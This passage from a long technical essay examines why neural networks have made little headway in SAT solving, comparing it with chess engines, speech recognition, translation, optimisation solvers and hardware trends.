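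The proof uses the generator's random bits as a certificate for the label. Anyone who has the bits can rerun the generator and confirm that it produces this example with this label. This works whether the label is "yes" or "no", so the labelling task is in both NP and coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, no problem in both classes is NP-hard.

For example, a generator can build a formula around a planted solution. It first picks a setting of the variables, say *a* true, *b* false and *c* true. It then draws random clauses and discards any that this setting violates, so it would discard "not *a*, or *b*" and keep "*a* or *b*". The finished formula is certain to have a solution, because the planted setting satisfies every clause, and no solver is needed to check.

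But discarding the clauses that the secret setting violates biases the rest. A clause with three variables has eight possible patterns of "not", and the secret setting violates exactly one of them. In the remaining seven, each variable appears four times in the form that the secret setting makes true and three times in the other form. With enough clauses, counting how often each variable appears with "not" reveals the secret setting. A network could therefore score very well by learning to count, without learning anything about solving formulas in general.

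Yehuda and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network to decide whether one database query's results always include another's. They labelled a small set of query pairs with the theorem prover Vampire, then altered each pair to make 99 more with the same label. The network was right on 94.2% of new examples made in the same way. It was less accurate on a complete list of 537 million small query pairs, and less accurate still on a set of larger ones.

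People can easily read too much into the theorem, because a task that is not NP-hard can still be extremely difficult. Factoring large numbers, phrased as a yes-or-no question, is in both NP and coNP, yet there is no published polynomial-time method for it on ordinary computers. The theorem also matters less for industrial SAT than it might seem, because the unsatisfiable formulas that a generator must miss are those without short proofs. If a CDCL solver shows within an hour that a formula has no solution, that formula has a proof short enough to write down in an hour. So the theorem is a good reason to distrust test scores on generated data, but it can't explain why networks lose to CDCL on formulas that CDCL solves.

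### NeuroSAT and larger formulas

The best-known attempt to train on generated formulas is NeuroSAT, which Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. They generated the training formulas in nearly identical pairs to avoid statistics that gave away the answer.

Their generator adds random clauses one at a time, running MiniSat after each, until a clause makes the formula unsatisfiable. That formula is one half of the pair. The generator makes the other half by flipping a single alternative in the last clause, for example from "*a*" to "not *a*". This always makes the formula satisfiable again. Without the last clause, the formula has at least one solution, and every such solution makes all the alternatives in that clause false. The flip makes one of them true, so these solutions satisfy the new formula.

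The theorem doesn't apply to the generator because it calls a solver, which can take exponential time. But the formulas have to be small enough for the solver to handle millions of them.

The network trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and its only feedback was whether each formula had a solution. On new formulas with 40 variables, it was right 85% of the time. It almost never predicted a solution where there was none, and for 70% of the satisfiable formulas the team could extract a solution from its internal activations. It also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded small graph puzzles, such as colouring problems, though it had trained only on random formulas.

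These problems are easy for a conventional solver such as MiniSat, which backtracks about ten times on a typical formula of this size. NeuroSAT solved 25% of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, and needed four times as many rounds of computation as in training. It could not prove that a formula had no solution. Selsam and colleagues conceded that they saw no obvious path to beating existing solvers.

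They also hid one of three known contradictions in every unsatisfiable training formula. The same kind of network reached 100% accuracy, apparently by memorising the three patterns. Generated data is risky because it can let a network learn this kind of shortcut.

Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, returned to NeuroSAT's design with a simpler network and a better training method. Many formulas have several solutions, and ordinary training penalises a network for moving towards a different one from the solution on file. They had a conventional solver find whichever solution was closest to the network's current answer and trained towards that. They also measured how the results depend on the size of the training formulas:

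| Variables in the test formula | Satisfiable formulas solved after training on up to 40 variables | After training on up to 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 36.5% |

The right-hand column falls, rises at 200 variables and then falls again, so the individual figures are probably noisy, but the difference at 400 variables is too large to dismiss. Both training sets contained 25,000 pairs, so the improvement came from larger formulas rather than more of them. This gives some support to the view that data was the obstacle. But 400 variables is far fewer than the millions that conventional solvers can handle, and Mojžíšek and colleagues say their networks can't compete on real-world problems.

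### Plenty of data, and still behind

If scarce data were the whole explanation, networks should outperform other solvers on random formulas, where examples can be generated as needed and the test can match the training data exactly. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this test in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They trained networks on 168,000 random formulas with three variables per clause and 84,000 with four. The test formulas came from the same generator and had at most 256 variables.

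The strongest conventional method was a simple local search that picks variables at random from unsatisfied clauses and sometimes flips one even when that leaves more clauses unsatisfied. With three variables per clause, it solved 99.98% of the formulas known to be satisfiable, while NeuroSAT solved 84% and a later network called QuerySAT solved 92%. With four variables per clause, local search solved 95%, NeuroSAT 48% and QuerySAT 67%.

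More training might have narrowed these gaps, since the original NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas. But more formulas could easily be generated, so a lack of natural data does not explain the loss to such a simple method.

A second difficulty is that realistic problems differ from the training data. In *FrontierCO* (2025), Feng, Sun and colleagues compared 16 machine-learning methods with the best conventional solvers on eight kinds of optimisation problem. They trained the learning methods on generated problems and tested them on problems from competitions and public collections, allowing each solver an hour per problem. The conventional solvers generally did much better, though a few programs written by language models beat them.

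LEHD is a neural method that plans a tour through a list of cities. On a standard benchmark of generated maps, its tours were within 0.72% of the best known. On another benchmark, FrontierCO, the gap averaged 10% on the easier maps and 77% on the harder ones. The two benchmarks define the gap slightly differently, but not enough to matter here. Unfamiliar data explains only part of the larger gap. The hardest map has 10 million cities, and LEHD, which runs its network once for every city it adds to the tour, ran out of time. FrontierCO counts that as a gap of 100%.

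Training on generated maps did help, though. Another method, DIFUSCO, combines a network with a simple rule that reverses stretches of the tour whenever this shortens it. On the easier maps, the rule alone gave a gap of 20.09%, and adding the network reduced it to 4.19%. The best conventional solver, LKH-3, had a gap of 0.03%.

### Doing without natural data

Optimists about learning can point out that labels are unnecessary when answers can be checked exactly. The theorem covers only generators that supply labels, and Yehuda and colleagues exempt methods that don't need them, such as reinforcement learning.

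QuerySAT, which comes from *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021), works this way. The network gives each variable a probability of being true, and the formula itself supplies the score. Take the clause "*a*, or not *b*", which fails only if *a* is false and *b* is true. If the network gives *a* a probability of 0.6 and *b* a probability of 0.5, the clause fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it scores 0.8. Training adjusts the network to minimise

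−Σ log *V*(*c*),

where *V*(*c*) is the score of clause *c* and the sum runs over all the clauses. The total reaches zero only when every clause is certain to hold, which means that the network has found a solution.

Skenderi and colleagues found that NeuroSAT did far better when trained this way than with labels. In Mojžíšek and colleagues' tests, this training left fewer clauses unsatisfied on average, but the network that found complete solutions most often had been trained with labels. The score is not much help when a formula has no solution. The reward then has to come from the solver's own work. Tönshoff and Grohe, for example, rewarded advice that led the solver to make fewer decisions.

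A program can also generate its own training data, as Go programs did by playing against themselves. In SAT, one formula can provide many training examples if the solver replays its search with different guesses. Cotnareanu and colleagues got 15,000 examples for their contradiction-finding network from 15 formulas.

Go is always the same game, so a program that plays itself practises the task it will face. A SAT solver has to handle many kinds of problem, and replaying a scheduling formula a thousand times doesn't teach a network much about formulas from cryptography. Self-generated data can make up for a lack of labels or of examples within one kind of problem, but not for a lack of variety.

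The shortage of natural training data matters less to someone who has only one kind of problem to solve. When engineers optimise a circuit, for example, they use SAT to check that the new version still does the same thing as the old one. Cotnareanu and colleagues had 78,730 formulas from such checks, all derived from 29 circuits. Their contradiction-finding network also worked on circuits it had not seen in training, once they adjusted the threshold for its predictions. NeuroCore's gain on a single family of scheduling problems also suggests that the shortage matters less in such cases.

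Some companies have had large training sets of their own for years, roughly comparable to ImageNet. If data had been the main obstacle, they should have been able to train solvers that were much faster on their own formulas. Perhaps some did so privately, but the published gains on narrow families of formulas are mostly modest.

### Too little data, or too little to learn

A rival explanation for the same results is that a formula may contain few patterns that a network could learn from other formulas and that the solver wouldn't quickly find anyway. In that case, more data wouldn't help much.

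The usual test problems can't show whether too little data was the obstacle. Random formulas are plentiful but have little structure to learn, while the SAT competition's formulas have structure but are few and varied. If a network fails on both, the cause could be a lack of data or a lack of structure.

Another possibility is that the structure exists but the usual networks can't represent it. For example, the formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)" requires exactly one of the two variables to be true. The variables play identical roles, so a standard graph network that starts with the same numbers at every node can't give them different values, however many examples it trains on.

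Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, took satisfiable formulas, forced everything that a graph neural network can't tell apart to have the same value, and tested whether a solution remained. One did for nearly all random formulas, but for only 234 of 448 competition formulas. Good results on random formulas can therefore hide a weakness that shows up on industrial ones. Mojžíšek and colleagues get around this limit by giving the nodes random starting numbers, which lets the network tell them apart. The limit also matters less when a network only advises a solver, because the network doesn't have to produce a whole solution.

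In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues ran a small experiment on the same question, training two neural networks to find good junctions for connecting a set of points with the shortest total length. The one trained on problems where lengths were distances on a flat map learned quickly, while the one trained on graphs without that geometry made no progress. Both had correct answers to learn from, so a lack of labels can't explain the difference.

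A better experiment would use a large collection of formulas with real structure, such as the circuit checks. Researchers could train the same network on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then 50,000 formulas, and measure how much it speeds up a current solver on circuits it has never seen. They should compare the results with random advice, which matched NeuroCore on competition problems, and repeat the test with a network that can break ties. If the speed-up keeps growing with the number of formulas, data was the obstacle. If it levels off early for both networks, there was probably little more to learn, at least for networks of this kind.

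Before collecting more formulas, the researchers could run an easier check by giving the solver the exact answers that the network is supposed to predict, computed in advance however long that takes. If even perfect predictions save little time, the network is learning to predict the wrong thing, and more formulas won't help.

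## The view that decades of engineering left newcomers little room

The decades people have spent tuning SAT solvers could explain why deep learning made so little difference. A network that learns something useful about SAT still has to beat a whole tuned system, so one better idea isn't enough. If the idea works, the developers of an established solver can add it to their own program, especially when everyone's code is public, and the gain then appears as a new version of the old solver.

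Suppose an established solver has ten techniques that each make it 15% faster. Together they make it about four times as fast, since 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4. A new solver that uses an idea that doubles its speed, but none of the ten techniques, runs half as fast as the established one. Once developers add the same idea to the established solver, it runs four times as fast as the new one.

### What a new SAT solver has to match

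Most of what makes Kissat fast came from its predecessors. Its JKU home page, *Kissat SAT Solver*, describes it as a condensed and improved rewrite of CaDiCaL, which Armin Biere introduced in 2017. CaDiCaL itself combines ideas from many earlier solvers.

Clause learning came from GRASP. Chaff sped up propagation by watching only two alternatives per clause. A clause can't force anything while two of its alternatives are still open, so the solver can ignore it until one of the watched alternatives becomes false. SatELite made variable elimination practical. If *a* appears only in "*a*, or *b*" and "not *a*, or *c*", the solver can replace both clauses with "*b*, or *c*" and set *a* aside until it has a solution. Later solvers added phase saving, which records each variable's last value and tries it first next time.

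The full list is much longer. *CaDiCaL 2.0* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2024) shows 14 techniques for simplifying formulas and seven for the search itself. A new solver would also need to use them at the right moments. CaDiCaL regularly interrupts its search to simplify the formula, and each technique has its own rule for when to run.

Biere started CaDiCaL partly to give people with new ideas a solver whose code they could read and change. Leading solvers were getting harder to modify, and a 2016 workshop in Toronto showed that even specialists had trouble saying which components of a modern solver mattered.

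Making a solver reliable also takes work. When the Kissat team reran a 2002 version of the solver zChaff, all nine solutions it produced were wrong, according to JKU's *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*. The competition now disqualifies a solver for a single wrong solution, and a new technique has to come with proofs that the checker can verify in time. In 2023, a version of Kissat combined with BreakID, a tool for exploiting symmetry, was among the top performers but lost because the checker ran out of time on several of its proofs.

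Few entrants start from scratch under these conditions. In 2022, the top ten solvers were all derived from Kissat. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of Kissat in the first three places, with 327, 321 and 317 problems solved out of 400. The winner was another team's modification of Kissat, and it beat the version that Biere and his colleagues entered. Of the 22 programs in the organisers' plots, 12 have "Kissat" in their names.

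The competition makes it easy to build on other people's solvers by requiring entrants to publish their code. An earlier solver, Forklift, dominated in 2003 and came first in 2004, but the Kissat team couldn't get a copy to include in their comparison.

Developers do add outside ideas to established solvers. The 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, added a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma to Kissat. If a schedule uses five identical lorries, swapping two of them changes nothing, so the solver needs to consider only one of the equivalent arrangements. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) describes how the developers of the parallel solver Mallob worked with Satsuma's developers to add it to Mallob.

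### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Chess programs had been through even more engineering. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2016. It judged positions by handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that provably can't change the choice of move, and it used many chess-specific rules to skip lines that merely looked bad.

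In 2017 the AI company DeepMind replaced nearly all of this at once with AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and trained a large network by playing against itself. For each position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates the result of the game, and the search concentrates on the moves that look best.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Critics objected that the fixed limit of one minute per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage.

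A bigger match addressed that complaint by giving each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reported that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero won even when Stockfish had ten times as much time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much.

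So a newcomer can beat a whole tuned system. The win was smaller than its reputation suggests, though. AlphaZero scored 57.45% in the long match, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Chess programs had been gaining around 50 points a year in the decades that Grace studied, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead. (Strong programs draw so often that Elo differences between them shrink, and the time-odds games make the lead look larger.)

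Stockfish also kept improving. AlphaZero's main opponent in these matches was Stockfish 8, from 2016. A week before the full results came out in December 2018, Stockfish's developers released version 10, which Computer Chess Index (2026) rates 43 to 97 points above version 8, depending on the time limit.

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design. By 2020 it was about as strong as Stockfish. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports that Leela won a 200-game final that year in which only 26 games were decisive. Leela had also won Season 17 of TCEC. Stockfish, still using its handcrafted evaluation, won the next season's final 53.5–46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*.

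### A network small enough for Stockfish

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network. Its design, NNUE, came from programs for shogi (Japanese chess), where Yu Nasu had introduced it in 2018. The network replaces only the handcrafted evaluation and leaves the alpha-beta search in place.

NNUE is fast because a move changes very little on the board. The network's input is a list of yes-or-no facts of the form "my king is on this square, and one of my knights is on that square". cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* counts about 41,000 of these from each player's point of view, of which at most 30 are true at once. Training gives each fact a list of 256 numbers. For each player, the program keeps a running total of the lists for the true facts.

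When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square from each total and adds the list for its new square. If the knight captures a piece, the program also subtracts that piece's list. When a king moves, the program has to recompute that player's total from scratch. Three much smaller layers then turn the two totals into a single score. An ordinary move therefore uses only about 18,000 of the network's numbers, whereas a naive calculation would go through all 10.5 million twice.

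The network roughly halved Stockfish's speed on an ordinary processor, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. In the break-even rule, *c* was therefore about 2, compared with roughly 1,000 for AlphaZero on its special hardware.

Developers had the old version of Stockfish score millions of positions by searching several moves ahead, then trained the network to predict those scores from the position alone. *Chess AI* (2021) compares the effect to multiplying the depth of the search.

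Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 test games on one processor thread and 89 over 40,000 games on eight. Version 12, the first release with the network, also included other tuning. The ratings from Computer Chess Index make it possible to size the jump in years:

| | 8-second games | 1-minute games | 2.4-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo gained per year, version 8 to 11 (2016–2020) | 39 | 32 | 41 |
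| Elo gained from version 11 to 12 (2020) | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| Size of the jump, in years of earlier progress, minus the 0.6 years between the two releases | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Elo gained per year, version 12 to 18 (2020–2026) | 42 | 26 | 25 |

(The times are per player, and each move adds up to about a second.)

Version 12 was a big step for one release, but none of these jumps was close to ten years of progress. Gains stayed high only until version 14 in 2021, by which point Stockfish was 1.6 to 4.9 years ahead of its old trend. Over the whole period since version 12, yearly gains have averaged about the same as before in the fastest games and less in the others.

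Stockfish's developers repeatedly used Leela, a rival engine, to improve their training data. According to Stockfish's release notes, Leela's developers provided billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, which were used to train version 14. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers used a Leela network to rescore all of their training positions, by then hundreds of billions. According to its release notes, version 19 was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

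Stockfish's developers deleted its handcrafted evaluation in August 2023. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, it was by then about 250 points weaker than the network. So the old program won by giving up a large part of its original design.

Stockfish is still the TCEC champion. It beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the 2025 final. In the final that ended in April 2026, it beat Reckless 59–41 for its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela had finished third in the qualifying league with 31 points, behind Stockfish on 35 and Reckless on 34.

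The chess engine Reckless counts against the view that newcomers have little room. Its author, Arseniy Surkov, first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that it came 22nd in its first event there and eighth in the next, and it then reached the final within months. Like Stockfish, Reckless uses a conventional search with a small network. Because so many of the techniques are public, a newcomer no longer has to spend decades rediscovering them.

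### Speech and translation

Decades of engineering did not protect the older methods in speech recognition from deep learning. From the 1980s, most speech systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of short states, each a fragment of a sound. A statistical formula called a Gaussian mixture scored how well each slice of audio fitted each state. Researchers in large groups spent their careers improving these systems.

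In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network. On recorded phone conversations, the share of words the system got wrong fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The following year, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups published a survey with similar results. The error rate of Google's voice input system fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, even though the older version had trained on much more speech.

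The survey also contains a result that supports the view. The system that got 27.4% of words wrong had trained on 309 hours of speech. Another system of the older kind, trained on 2,000 hours and adjusted for individual speakers, got 18.6% wrong, almost exactly the same as the network. In 2011 a fully tuned older system could still match the network, though it needed more than six times as much data.

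Translation changed even faster. Google's old system was phrase-based: it pieced together translations of short word sequences found in bilingual texts. In 2016 Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google had people rate translations of simple sentences from 0 to 6, and reported that a neural system narrowed the gap between the old system's scores and human translators' by 60% on average. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. The neural system closed 87% of the gap for that pair and 58% from English to Chinese. Google began switching its public service to the neural system that September, and by August 2017 Facebook had moved all its translation to neural networks.

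The phrase-based method was about 15 years old when this happened. Clause learning was about the same age in 2012, and it is still the core of every leading SAT solver. Hidden Markov models in speech recognition were older than either. So we can't predict from a method's age alone whether a neural network will displace it, or how quickly.

Whether developers can add the new part to the old system doesn't determine the size of the gain either. Microsoft's researchers put their network inside a conventional speech system, keeping the hidden Markov models and the search for the likeliest sentence, and used the old system to label the training data. The network removed a third of the errors in one step, even though the arrangement was much like the one Stockfish adopted nine years later.

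Translation developers first tried adding neural networks to their existing systems. In 2014, Jacob Devlin and colleagues at the research company BBN added one to a conventional system and raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, by three points, a large gain at the time. Neural systems still replaced the whole design within about three years.

If a new component makes a system twice as good, adding it to the incumbent makes the incumbent twice as good. Copying determines whose program wins, but the gain still appears in the performance record. Copying can spread a gain over several releases, as it did in chess. The neural network was worth about 90 Elo points when Stockfish's developers added it and about 250 three years later, though some of the difference may exist only because they had little reason to keep improving the handcrafted evaluation.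 A gain that arrives all at once, as it did in speech recognition, would still be visible in the record.

### What the view needs

This explanation fits SAT worst, because SAT developers have been so open to outside ideas. Researchers can show that a neural network helps by attaching it to Kissat and keeping all of the solver's engineering, without having to build a better solver from scratch. The NeuroBack team did this, and Kissat solved 3–5% more problems. If the main obstacle were the work of rebuilding a tuned system, their network should have had an effect more like NNUE's.

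A better version of the argument is that engineering had already fixed many of the mistakes a network could fix. Vampire's results fit this well. Learned guidance added far less to a carefully built schedule of many strategies than to a single fixed strategy, though the two tests used different problems. The schedule probably made up for many of the bad choices the network would have avoided.

But Stockfish was carefully tuned too, and its network raised its rating by 90 points straight away. The outcome seems to depend on whether more work on the old method was still producing improvements, and whether the system contained a judgement that people couldn't capture well in rules. A person can hear that a sound is a "t" or see that a king is in danger without being able to write down a good formula for it. Speech systems and chess programs both had a component that made this kind of judgement,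 and a network could replace it without disturbing the rest. Nobody has a good sense of which of a million variables a SAT solver should guess next, and so far networks don't seem to be much good at choosing one either, even though the solver's guessing rule looks like a component they could replace in the same way.

The condition that the old method has little room left to improve is harder to apply. Error rates on telephone speech had barely improved for most of the decade before 2011, which would have been a useful warning. But the system with 2,000 hours of training data shows that the old method could still improve. Stockfish was gaining 30 to 40 points a year before 2020, with no sign of stalling, and the network produced a moderate gain rather than a break in the trend. The pattern is only plausible, because it rests on four fields and on conditions chosen after the results were known.

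This view does at least imply that neural methods should have their best chance in SAT solving once conventional ideas stop producing gains. That hasn't happened yet. The competition winners in 2023 and 2026 both combined an existing solver with a conventional tool for rewriting the formula before the search.

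## The view that progress follows hardware

SAT solvers run on much faster computers than they did in 1997, and people often cite hardware to explain the steady pace of progress. They tend to merge two claims. One is that search-heavy fields improve because computers do, so progress stays steady whatever methods people use. The other is that deep learning suited graphics processors and exact search didn't. Graphics processors, chips designed for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once. If exact search couldn't use them, the search-heavy fields didn't benefit from the fastest growth in computing.

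These claims pull in opposite directions. In one, hardware carried the search-heavy fields along, and in the other it left them behind.

### Old SAT solvers on a new computer

Biere and colleagues ran every solver in their museum on identical machines, so the rise from 7 solved problems to 284 came entirely from software. Users also got faster computers over the same years. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested whether software or hardware mattered more by running three old solvers on a new computer and three new solvers on an old one.

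The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one, from 2019, had a Xeon. Each solver got 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula. The 200 formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
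| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19, 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80, a slight advantage for software. But if a formula counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solves it, both teams score 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

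The table also suggests that the two kinds of progress don't simply add up. Old solvers on the old computer averaged 53 formulas. The new computer alone added 27 to that, and new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum, so there is no clean way to divide the credit. (Part of the excess may come from the choice of formulas, which seem to suit recent solvers on recent computers.)

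Some solvers benefited far more from the new computer than others. After twenty years of hardware progress, GRASP solved three more formulas and siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, but on the old computer it solved fewer formulas than MiniSat from 2008, which solved 84. On the new computer, MapleSat19 solved 195 and MiniSat solved 178. Fichte and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that developers had tuned MapleSat19 for modern hardware.

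This is one experiment with six main solvers and one set of formulas. Fichte and colleagues didn't check whether the solvers' answers were correct. That could make the old solvers look better than they were, since the Kissat team later found that a 2002 version of zChaff gave only wrong solutions.

### Twenty years of linear and mixed-integer programming

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured progress in linear programming and in mixed-integer programming, which also requires some variables to be whole numbers. For each test problem, they compared the fastest of several leading solvers from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020, running both on the same modern computer. To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran the same old code on an old computer and a new one.

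Hardware made the solvers about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made them another 9 times faster on linear programs and another 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs, for total speedups of about 180 and 1,000 times. For mixed-integer programs, this works out to a speedup of about 22% a year from algorithms and about 16% a year from hardware.

These averages cover only the problems the old solvers could finish within a day, which was 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems. In the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the field's standard collection, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues decline to turn this into a single speed-up, because the result would depend almost entirely on the time limit and the penalty for failing. Different choices gave them speed-ups of anywhere from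 37 to 8,125 times.

Faster computers would also have helped the old solvers little. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a computer twelve times as fast would have brought just 14 more problems within two hours, while newer algorithms added well over a hundred. Hardware mattered more for very large linear programs, where Koch and colleagues give much of the credit to the switch to 64-bit computing, which let programs use more than four gigabytes of memory.

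Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 is equivalent to doubling every three and a half years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from algorithms between 1991 and 2015, and a 570,000-fold speedup from hardware over nearly the same period. The higher figures include the 1990s, when progress was faster, and Koch and colleagues' average leaves out the problems on which new solvers improved most. None of these estimates supports the idea that solvers improved only because computers did.

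### Chess, and two ways to measure the same progress

Hardware appears to account for nearly all the progress in computer chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49% among Go programs.

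The amount of computing that chess programs used grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add about 34 points a year, and the programs gained 37.6. Better algorithms therefore seem to account for almost none of the gain.

But the programs with more computing power were mostly the later ones, which also had better algorithms. Fitting a line through such data attributes the effects of both to hardware. Thompson and colleagues accept that trends over time can't normally show what caused what. They rely instead on engineers' experiments, which show that more computing improves the results, but not that it accounts for 88% of the progress.

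A change of hardware can also look like a sudden improvement in the programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in a Swedish rating list between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years. The list's organisers had just moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times as much memory, and a strong new program, Rybka 3, arrived at the same time.

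Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the split between hardware and software depends on the level of play. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he proposed two matches. In the first, the old program runs on its original computer, and the tester finds how little computing power the new program needs to keep up. This measures how much better the software has become at the task the old program's developers faced. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the tester finds how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. This result also includes any work the newer developers did to use bigger computers.

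Christiano made a rough estimate using Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, and Stockfish 8. With Stockfish's algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern computers and the old algorithms, the same win would have cost less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware looks much more important than software. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because almost no amount of computing power would get the old program there.

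A chess program gains less from each doubling of speed as it gets faster. Estimates in the discussion of Christiano's post start at about 300 Elo points per doubling at very low speeds and fall to about 30 after ten doublings. The usual rule of a fixed gain per doubling therefore holds only over a limited range. An old program on a slow computer gains a lot from faster hardware.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran a smaller version of Christiano's second match, between Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. Good home computers had become about eight times faster over that period, which was enough to close 30–50% of the gap in Elo, depending on the rating list. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 also includes the neural network that its developers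 added in 2020, so not all of the software's share of the improvement comes from conventional engineering.

In both SAT and mixed-integer programming, a fast computer quickly solves problems that were hard in 2000, but old solvers fail on most of today's hard problems no matter how fast the computer is.

### New algorithms that wait for faster computers

Hardware might still set the pace indirectly, because some algorithms are worth using only on a fast computer. Fichte and colleagues' data contain an example. Donald Knuth wrote a simple SAT solver that doesn't learn clauses, and a separate program that simplifies formulas first. On the 1999 computer, his solver solved six formulas alone and four with the simplifier, so someone testing the idea then would have thought it useless. On the 2019 computer, it solved four alone and 45 with the simplifier.

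Neural networks for chess may be another case. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that modern Stockfish, running on a home computer from 1994, can match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs built around neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines. Faster computers also help developers test ideas. Stockfish's developers measured the benefit of their network over tens of thousands of games, which would have been infeasible in the 1990s.

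If new algorithms become useful only as computers improve, and computers improve steadily, then overall progress should be fairly steady too. This is the best version of the claim that progress follows hardware, and it is probably partly true. It explains why software and hardware have contributed similar amounts to progress in several fields.

This view doesn't explain the contrast with deep learning, though. Speech recognition benefited from the same steadily improving computers, yet a neural network removed a third of the errors in one step. An algorithm that needs a certain amount of computing power can be useless one year and far ahead of its rivals a few years later. To explain why there was no similar jump in SAT solving, we need to know why exact search gained less from the new hardware.

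### The hardware lottery

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) offers such a reason. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on graphics processors, which do these multiplications in parallel. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics processors.

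Hooker also describes an earlier period, the 1980s, when several specialised machines, including those of Japan's "fifth generation" project, suited logic programming languages but ran neural networks poorly. These machines failed commercially, so logic programs ended up running on the same ordinary processors as other software.

Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman explain in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (2026) why SAT solvers have mostly stayed on ordinary processors. A CDCL solver spends most of its time on propagation. When one of the two alternatives it watches in a clause becomes false, the solver searches the clause for another to watch. Where it looks in memory next depends on what it finds. The few sophisticated cores in an ordinary processor handle this well.

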